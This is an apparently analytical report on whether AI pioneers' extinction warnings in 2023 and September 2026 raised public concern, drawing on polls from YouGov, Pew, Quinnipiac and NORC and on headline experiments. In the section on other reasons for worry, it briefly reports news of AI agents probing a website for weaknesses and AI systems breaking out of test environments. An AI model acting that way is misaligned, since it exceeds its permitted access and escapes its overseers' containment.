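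The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question, preferably from the same pollster. Rethink Priorities asked Americans the same question about everyday worry in April and June 2023. On 14 April, before Hinton left Google, an estimated 71% of American adults worried at most a little in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In early June, after Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement, the figure was 68%. An American picked at random in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one picked at random in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

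## Did public concern rise after May 2023, and did the rise last?

The share of people in Britain who picked robots or AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in about June 2023. But ChatGPT came out between those two polls, so the warnings may have had little to do with the rise. In American polls, concern that AI will end the human race was slightly lower six months after the warnings than before them, fell further in 2024, and was back near its old level by April 2026. More Americans now name AI unprompted when pollsters ask about extinction, though most of that increase came after April 2024.

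### Britain's jump in 2023

YouGov lets people in Britain choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list that includes nuclear war and the bees dying out. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. The share was 17% in results published the week after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, tried to reassure people who had read about the CAIS statement.

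Chance can't explain a change of that size. If each poll had 2,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error on the change would be

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 2,000 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.02,

or two percentage points either way. That would put the true rise between about 8 and 12 points. Real polls are a little less precise, because weighting adds some error and samples can be smaller (YouGov (2022) interviewed 1,747 people that January), but not nearly enough to matter.

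AI was also the only cause on the list to gain, while nuclear war fell from 61% to 55%. This suggests that Britons hadn't just become gloomier in general or started ticking more boxes, since other causes should then have risen too. The gain also seems unlikely to have come from people who ticked nuclear war just after Russia invaded Ukraine and switched that choice to AI by 2023. In January 2022, before the invasion, only 43% ticked nuclear war, but AI was no more popular then than in February.

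Support for preparing against AI rose even more. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier and 37 more than in 2016, which implies about 44% in early 2022 and 27% in 2016. So almost half of the rise came before ChatGPT existed and before Hinton or Bengio had become famous for their warnings. By January 2022, support for planning had already changed more for AI than for any other threat YouGov asked about. The rise then sped up, from roughly three points a year to 20 points in little more than a year.

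### What could have caused it

The 15 months between the British polls included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement when explaining the result. The polls would show the same rise whether the warnings had caused all of it or it had been complete by April 2023.

YouGov asked the same British question on 21–23 January 2022 and again soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in late February. The share naming nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares naming other causes stayed about the same. The polls were only a few weeks apart and one piece of news about nuclear weapons dominated that period, so it is hard to think of another explanation for the rise. A similar pair of polls in late April and early June 2023 would have been far better evidence about the pioneers' effect than a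 pair 15 months apart.

The ten-point rise in the share naming AI leaves open what sort of change took place. Over the same period, the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at 9–11%. If an extra tenth of the population had come to expect AI to kill everyone within a few decades, that share would have roughly doubled, unless these people already expected extinction from another cause. Most of those who newly chose AI therefore probably expected the danger later or not at all, since someone can think extinction almost impossible and still choose AI as a likelier cause than an asteroid.

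Britons also did not come to think of AI mainly in terms of extinction. In another survey from around that time, YouGov found that 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as its effects on jobs and society.

A poll taken so close to the CAIS statement can't show whether the jump in Britain lasted. YouGov's *Nuclear weapons* polling page lists a later British survey, from January 2025, on the likely causes of extinction, which would be the natural place to check. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because the question was about concern over a "threat" and didn't have respondents weigh AI against nuclear war.

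In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans the British question with the same list of answers, and 16% chose robots or AI, almost the same as the British figure two years earlier. The other answers were also close, with 55% choosing nuclear war in both countries. If Americans had followed the same path as Britons, this would suggest that the higher level lasted, but it is only weak evidence because there is no American reading from before ChatGPT.

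### American concern about the end of the human race

The American data are better for judging whether any change lasted, because YouGov has asked the same question several times over three years. In the table below, the first figure is from YouGov (2023), the December 2024 figure is from *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a report of the results by the trade site MarketingProfs, and the latest is from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

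| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

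Both 46% readings come from before Hinton left Google on 1 May 2023, so they are the baseline for his departure and the CAIS statement, though people sometimes quote them as evidence that the warnings worked. Concern had not risen above that baseline by November 2023. It was ten points below it at the end of 2024 and about level with it in spring 2026.

In the first six months, the larger change was among people who were not concerned. On 3 April 2023, 17% of Americans told YouGov they were "not at all concerned" about AI ending the human race. By 20 November, after the best-known warnings, that share had grown to 23%, a rise well outside the margin of error of about two points on the change. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share fell from 53% to 48% over the same period. By April 2026, the "not at all concerned" share was back down to 16%, and 54% of those with an opinion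 were concerned.

April 2023 is an imperfect baseline because GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out only weeks earlier. Concern may already have been unusually high, in which case some of the later fall was a return to normal, and a comparison that starts in April would miss any effect of the letter.

The low point in 2024 is evidence against the view that the warnings produced a lasting rise in concern. Hinton won the Nobel Prize that October, which gave reporters a new reason to ask about the dangers of AI. Yet in a poll that began seven weeks later, only 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction. Concern might have been even lower without the prize, but there is no sign of a jump.

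In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. One would expect the reverse if people had become less concerned by getting used to chatbots. Neither comparison rules out that explanation, though, because users differ from non-users in other ways. In the April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and young people may also have used chatbots more.

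Concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% at the end of June, a period that included Bengio's TED talk and Hinton's interview on *The Diary Of A CEO*. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, which makes the margin on the change nearly six. The rise is therefore only just large enough to be convincing, and it is weak evidence that either appearance had an effect.

Other worries grew at the same time. YouGov found that between March and June 2025, the shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose about five points. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% by June 2025. A general turn against AI explains all of these changes more simply than a talk about human extinction does, though such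 a talk might conceivably make people trust a chatbot's answers less.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

It is unclear whether those interviews took place before or after 8 September 2026, around when the new wave of warnings began, so the split isn't evidence about that wave. The last national reading with known dates is from April 2026, five months earlier. The starting point is also uncertain. YouGov asked its question at least three times in 2023, twice before Hinton's departure and once after. Both 2023 figures are below the April total of 46%, so either moderates and people without a clear ideology were more worried, or the comparison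 starts with the November poll.

If liberals were a quarter of the population and nobody else changed, a 19-point gain among liberals would raise the national figure by about five points. A large change in one group can therefore produce only a modest national trend, and opposite changes in two groups could leave the national figure flat.

Conservatives' concern did not change, which suggests that Hinton and Bengio did not persuade Americans in general that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. If they had, conservatives should have become more concerned too, since extinction would kill people of every political persuasion and conservatives in 2023 were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals.

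Expert warnings may still have affected public concern, but only in combination with politics. Liberals may trust scientists more, or may follow the newspapers and programmes in which Hinton appears. Alternatively, the warnings may have raised concern among conservatives too, while other messages, such as the need to stay ahead of China, lowered it again.

The timing counts against a delayed effect of the 2023 warnings, though. Suppose again that liberals are a quarter of the population. If 61% of them had already been concerned in December 2024, when the national figure was 36%, only about 28% of everyone else could have been concerned. That is far below the share of conservatives who were concerned in either 2023 or 2026. Most of the liberal increase therefore probably came after 2024, more than a year and a half after Hinton left Google. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January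 2025, which gave liberals and conservatives different reasons to trust the people in charge of AI policy.

Polls on broader questions show similar movements. Pew found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their figure had fallen nine points since 2023 while the Democrats' figure kept rising. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The political divide seems to be at least as much about technology and the people who run it as about extinction.

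The list question from August 2025 points the other way, since 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. The gap probably reflects views on AI less than views on climate change, which 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans chose. A Democrat who chose climate change, nuclear war and pandemics had no choices left for AI.

### What Americans name without a list

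The steadiest increase is in answers to a question that doesn't mention AI. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mention AI, robots or computers has risen each time, from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* adds a reading that was online by 30 August 2026, before that September's warnings.

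Each wave had only 300 respondents, so the individual steps are uncertain.

| Period | Change | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | +5 points | ±5 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | +3 points | ±5 to 6 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | +9 points | ±6 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | +10 points | ±7 |

Hinton's departure, the CAIS statement and the *60 Minutes* interview all fall in the year with the smallest increase. That year's three-point rise is compatible with no change or with a rise of eight points. But the share grew by five points in the four months before that year, when the news was mostly about ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by ten in roughly eight months of 2026. If the 2023 warnings had been the main thing making people think about AI, one would expect the share to have risen fastest just after April 2023, but it rose most slowly then.

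If Britons reacted to ChatGPT as these Americans seem to have done, part of the ten-point rise in Britain had already happened by the time Hinton resigned. This is a guess based on one small sample from another country, but it fits the order of events.

Otto, who reported the series for the Observatory in December 2025, called the method rough. Some respondents did not take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves, so the exact percentages mean little. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and they may follow technology news more closely than most Americans. These problems affect every wave, so they distort the trend less than the percentage in any one wave. The increase from 7% to 34% is also far too large to be sampling error.

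The Observatory attributes the latest increase in concern to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems misbehaving. Neither is a warning from a pioneer, although Hinton and Bengio may well have commented on both. The Observatory also thinks concern may now be rising about as fast as it did after ChatGPT's launch, but acknowledges that five readings are too few to be sure.

Between April 2023 and April 2026, YouGov's figure for concern showed no net change, while the Observatory's share for unprompted mentions at least doubled. People who already expressed worry when pollsters asked about AI may now think of it without being asked. That would be an important change for politics, but it would not mean that more people were worried.

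### Worry about AI in general

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. Most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. The table lists the questions that pollsters asked in the same form before and after 1 May 2023.

| Question | Before 1 May 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain: AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (Feb 2022) | 17% (about June 2023) |
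| YouGov, Britain: extinction event is likely in own lifetime | 9–11% (2022) | 9–11% (about June 2023) |
| YouGov, Britain: government should plan for threats from AI | 27% (2016), 44% (2022) | 64% (about June 2023) |
| YouGov, US: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory, US: name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (Dec 2022), 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024), 24% (Dec 2025), 34% (by Aug 2026) |
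| Pew, US: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |

Pew's question comes closest to showing a lasting rise in concern. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed within two points of the 2023 level in the three years since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Possible causes include the pioneers' warnings and the fact that millions of people had tried a chatbot.

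The question is about daily life, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction. A person can be more concerned than excited because of homework, deepfakes or automated phone menus at banks. Because the question compares concern with excitement, the results can also change when only excitement has changed. The share who were more excited fell from 15% in 2022 to 10% in 2023, but most of the shift came from people who had felt both equally.

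Trends also differed by age, even though the total was stable. Among adults aged 65 and over, concern rose from 45% in 2022 to 61% in 2023 and was 59% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it reached 59% and has since fallen to 47%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 29% to 42% in 2023, slipped to 39% in 2024, and reached 55% in 2026. A warning in 2023 might explain the first increase among adults under 30, but it is unlikely to explain the second. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason, since 73% of this group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

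Gallup's figures varied more. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share among young people again changed most, rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24% of employed Americans were concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The drop to 21% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

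These dips resemble the one in YouGov's extinction series. Opinion about AI seems to have been negative in 2023, milder in 2024 or early 2025, and negative again by 2026, whether the question was about society, jobs or human extinction. Warnings about extinction could have caused all of these changes only if they had also made people fear for their jobs. It seems more likely that people's general mood about AI changes in response to products and news, and that this mood affects their answers about extinction.

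A poll taken before the warnings had already found a rise in concern. In January 2023, at least three months before Hinton left Google, 55% of Americans in the Monmouth University Poll (2023) were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in April 2015. Most of the increase was in the "very worried" group, which grew from 16% to 25%. The 2023 sample was small, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the rise is probably real.

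The eight years between the two Monmouth polls included much besides ChatGPT, such as the earlier warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in 2023. Yet in 2023, people who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. If following AI news made people fear for humanity, the two groups should have differed.

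Monmouth found more worry among people aged 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%), but only ten weeks later YouGov found young people far more concerned. Monmouth interviewed people by telephone, YouGov used an online panel, and they asked different questions, so their results can't be joined into one trend. Doing so would wrongly suggest that concern fell by nine points, from Monmouth's 55% to YouGov's 46%, during the weeks when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out.

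### The weeks around the warnings

Changes over a year or more have too many possible explanations, so polls from the spring of 2023 deserve more weight. Most of these were conducted only before or only after the events. *Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) reports that 61% of Americans saw AI as a possible threat to civilisation in a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 9 to 15 May. The interviews began eight days after the news about Hinton, so the 61% should reflect any strong immediate effect of that news. But there is no matching poll from April, so nobody can tell whether the figure would have been 60% or 50% without it.

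The tightest comparison so far is between Rethink Priorities' April and June polls on everyday worry. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out before the April poll, so they confound this comparison much less than they do the British data. The AIMS survey interviewed people from April into July and could provide a tighter comparison if someone sorted its answers by date.

The share of adults who worried more than a little rose only three points in those seven weeks, from 29% to 32%. With about 2,400 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change is between two and three points, or somewhat more after weighting, so the true rise could have been close to zero or as much as about six points. Any rise would include the effects of Hinton's departure, the CAIS statement, the Senate hearing and everything else that happened in May, measured when the headlines were only days old.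 However, the polls asked about worry in daily life, so they could miss people who came to believe that AI might kill everyone but didn't often think about it.

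## What did polls show after the wave of warnings in September 2026?

Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that AI could endanger humanity. In the middle of the month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity, and a poll released on 30 September found 73% concerned that it could threaten human survival. Both polls came just after a widely read resignation and several other warnings, but no pollster seems to have asked either question in the weeks before the warnings, so it is unclear how much of this concern was new. One pollster asked about AI's effect on daily life in both March and September, and the answers hardly changed.

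### The warnings and who gave them

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and explained why on X. Coxon accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligent AI, and wrote that people in the industry privately feared it could end humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Why the latest AI warning is hitting differently*.

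Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 AI safety paper with Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei, also backed Coxon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Around 12 September, Amodei published a long essay calling on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay.

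Hinton had a smaller part in this wave than in 2023, when his departure from Google in May was the news. By 10 September the BBC had asked him about someone else's 10% estimate. He wouldn't call it unreasonable, but cautioned that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Vennavally-Rao quotes Hinton but not Bengio, and press reports of the first poll after the warnings name Amodei, Altman and Musk. A jump in concern that week would therefore be weak evidence that the pioneers had persuaded anyone, though three years of their warnings may have made people more willing to believe Coxon.

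Coxon's post had nearly 160 million views by the evening of 10 September. Even allowing for repeat views and viewers outside the United States, its audience was far larger than the roughly nine million people who watched a typical episode of *60 Minutes* around the time of Hinton's interview. According to SmarterArticles, Hubinger's estimate also spread beyond X, with coverage from CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios.

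A large audience makes an effect on national opinion easier to detect. A six-point rise in worry among people who heard about the warnings would raise the national share by four points if two-thirds of American adults heard about them, but by only two points if a third did. A poll of 2,000 people just before the warnings and another just after would probably have detected the four-point rise, since the margin of error on the change would have been about three points. The larger audience made September 2026 a better opportunity than May 2023 to measure an effect. But nobody outside Coxon's circle knew that the resignation was coming, and pollsters wrote many of their questions only afterward, in response to it.

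### What Americans told pollsters

The research firm Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within a week of the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which some reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. The remaining 15% apparently gave no view.

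It is hard to know what the 17% meant. Some may have been almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, while others may have thought only that it could. The "moderate" group is no easier to interpret, because people differ over what counts as a small chance of extinction.

Public First also asked Americans what they thought of the warnings, during a week of constant headlines. About half thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing.

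CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, last updated on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances, though pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the Associated Press on 24–28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Fear of extinction could explain these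 answers, but a person could also think AI is moving too fast because schools and employers can't keep up.

The NORC poll also gives an idea of how precise such surveys are. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points, but the published margin is 2.9, presumably because it allows for weighting and for the way NORC draws its sample. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of

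2,140 × (2.1 ÷ 2.9)² ≈ 1,100 people.

Public First's published margin of error of 2.2 points is what a simple random sample of the poll's size would have, so the real uncertainty in the poll's figures is probably larger.

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

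At least 40% of Americans (73% minus 33%) were therefore concerned about human survival but did not pick AI acting by itself as the greater danger. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus could be in this group. Coxon's and Christiano's warnings were mainly about AI that its makers can't control, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people accepted that argument.

Support for halting AI development depended on the alternatives offered. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing presumably prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one, so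 the two results do not show that support for a halt fell during September.

These results also don't show that the warnings made a pause more popular. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, between 57% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. The lower figures in 2026 don't prove that support fell either, because the 2023 question was about a pause with an end date and had no rival option about the benefits of AI.

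### Was concern higher than before?

The table sets three of the September questions beside the closest earlier American readings.

| Question in September 2026 | Result | Closest earlier reading | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | 53% very or somewhat likely (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | A "moderate risk" can be much less than "somewhat likely" |
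| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 55% at least somewhat worried (Monmouth, January 2023) | Different pollster, and more than three years of other news in between |
| Whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% more harm | Little different (same pollster, March 2026) | The question is not about extinction |

The first pair of polls could show a ten-point rise within a year even if nobody had changed their mind, because they worded their questions differently. Hubinger, with an estimate a little above 10%, could honestly have told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was "not very likely" to destroy humanity and told Public First that the risk was significant. He would then count as unworried in 2025 and worried in 2026 without having changed his belief. Many members of the public may think the same way.

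The polls show no clear rise in the share of people choosing the most pessimistic answer. In October 2025, 20% said AI was very likely to destroy humanity, and in September 2026, 17% said "almost certain". The second phrase is stronger, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a fall.

It is also tempting to read the step from 63% in mid-September to 73% at the end of the month as growing alarm. Part of the gap comes from people who gave no view, about 15% in the first poll and 2% in the second. Among those who did give one, the shares are almost the same:

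- Public First: 63 ÷ (63 + 22) ≈ 74%
- Quinnipiac: 73 ÷ (73 + 25) ≈ 74%

The close match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but it removes the apparent rise.

The Monmouth comparison is somewhat better, because both questions were about a threat to human existence. The share who were very worried or very concerned rose from 25% to 38%, and the total share who were worried or concerned rose by 18 points. Even allowing for differences between pollsters, Americans were probably more worried in September 2026 than in January 2023. But the September warnings could account for only a small part, if any, of a rise that took more than three years.

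A British result gives another reason for caution. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned about a threat to humanity from AI, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat. Britain isn't the United States, but the result shows that three-quarters of a country can report concern when asked about a possible "threat", even without a wave of warnings the week before. When YouGov asked Americans a narrower question in April 2026, about AI causing the end of the human race, 45% were concerned. If Quinnipiac had asked its survival question in March, the result might well have been close to 70%.

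Of the questions in the table, only the one about daily life was asked by the same pollster with the same wording before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed since March. This is evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general that month, but it is weaker evidence about whether concern about extinction changed.

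From 2023 to 2026, worry about extinction tended to move with people's general mood about AI, which made it hard to credit the warnings for any rise. Views on daily life stayed flat in September, so if concern about survival jumped, the warnings would be a better explanation than general mood. But there is no March figure to compare with the 73%, so nobody can tell whether it did.

### Britain

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings and linked its results to them. The rise mentioned in its title could have happened entirely before 8 September. The article appeared only a few days after Coxon's post, so any long trend would mostly cover the period before the post.

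YouGov (2026) also asked Britons on 10 September whether it was realistic or unrealistic that AI would end all human life. The share who chose "realistic" can't be compared with the 75% from December, because a person might think extinction unrealistic and still worry that AI will threaten humanity in some lesser way. YouGov's question about likely causes of extinction, on which the share choosing AI rose from 7% to 17% in 2023, would allow a better comparison if YouGov asked it again.

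Other surveys suggest that British worry was growing before Coxon resigned. By 12 September, Ipsos (2026) had reported that anxiety about technology in Britain was at record levels. The figures were a preview of an international survey due at the end of the month, so Ipsos had probably done most or all of the interviews before the warnings. The figures cover technology in general, so people may have been thinking of social media or online fraud as well as AI.

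Worry about work had also been growing before the warnings. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that 54% of British adults were worried about employment in July, up 13 points from a year earlier. A third thought AI could put their job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50. The report also found adults increasingly likely to believe that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. A comparison of British opinion in December 2025 and September 2026 would therefore combine these trends with any effect of the warnings.

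### Other reasons for worry that autumn

Reports of AI systems misbehaving are probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out. On the day *Politico* released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A 21-year-old in Toronto told Vennavally-Rao that reports of AI systems breaking out of test environments were unsettling, and that "they're starting to have a mind of their own". Incidents like these could have alarmed safety researchers and the public separately, much as ChatGPT may have done in 2023. Some people who read about the incidents would have become more worried even without the warnings.

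Progress in AI could have had a similar effect. Unprompted mentions of AI as a cause of extinction had risen before September in the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys, so part of any later increase may have continued that trend.

People brought up jobs even when reporters asked about human extinction. Two of the people Vennavally-Rao interviewed on the street in Toronto were already worried that AI was taking jobs or would soon threaten their career. The week before, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had warned that AI could cause mass unemployment and help people make bioweapons. In Minnesota, a truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, then mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people. We can't tell from a few interviews how common it is to have both kinds of worry, but the mixture makes answers to broad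 questions about concern harder to interpret.

The American midterm elections were also approaching. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and data centres had become an issue in major races. In the NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue. Some Democrats may have answered "too fast" partly because of their opinion of Trump.

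The political gap was smaller on the danger itself. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Equal shares of the two groups thought it almost certain. YouGov, which grouped people by ideology rather than by vote, found a wider split, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. If party loyalty had been the main reason for the September figures, Trump voters should have been much less likely than Harris voters to see a risk that the president was dismissing.

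Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom were calling for a slowdown. Yet 86% supported making those companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

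### October and November

The American polls cover only about the first three weeks after Coxon's resignation. As of early December, no pollster appears to have published a repeat of the question about human survival or the one about AI destroying humanity, so there is no good evidence on whether concern held or faded.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, online by late October, reports that Britons were especially concerned about privacy and trust, and that half used AI every week. People may have stopped thinking about extinction once the warnings were out of the headlines. It could equally be that YouGov asked about AI as a product, which would naturally put privacy first.

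People can keep using AI while still worrying about it. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, as SmarterArticles notes, while 53% of all respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

If Public First repeated its September question with a sample of the same size, the margin of error on the change would be about three points, or four after allowing for weighting the way NORC does. A fall from 63% to 58% would be convincing, but a fall to 61% would not. Even a clear fall would not show whether the September warnings had raised the figure, because there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

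## Do people believe more in the danger after reading or hearing a warning?

Yes, but the increase is usually small. In the largest experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whole articles, videos and a public talk seemed to have larger effects, but those tests had no control group. Researchers appear to have measured the change only within minutes or hours of the warning, so how long it lasts is unknown. On other subjects, about half of such an effect disappears within ten days.

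### Five headlines about extinction

An experiment can separate a warning's effect from the effect of other news, which the polls of September 2026 cannot do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting any answers. They mainly wanted to test the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.

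Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential threats from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The three experiments had different participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

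Hoes and Gilardi first asked about capability, or how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later realised that this question might mix up a problem's likelihood with its seriousness, so from May they also asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The likelihood question is the closest of the three to belief.

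The table shows how average ratings in the group that read about existential threats differed from those in the control group. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | P value | P value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
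| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
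| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses, 69 in all and 24 in June alone. Suppose the headlines had done nothing and the 24 tests were independent. The chance that at least one would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 is

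1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

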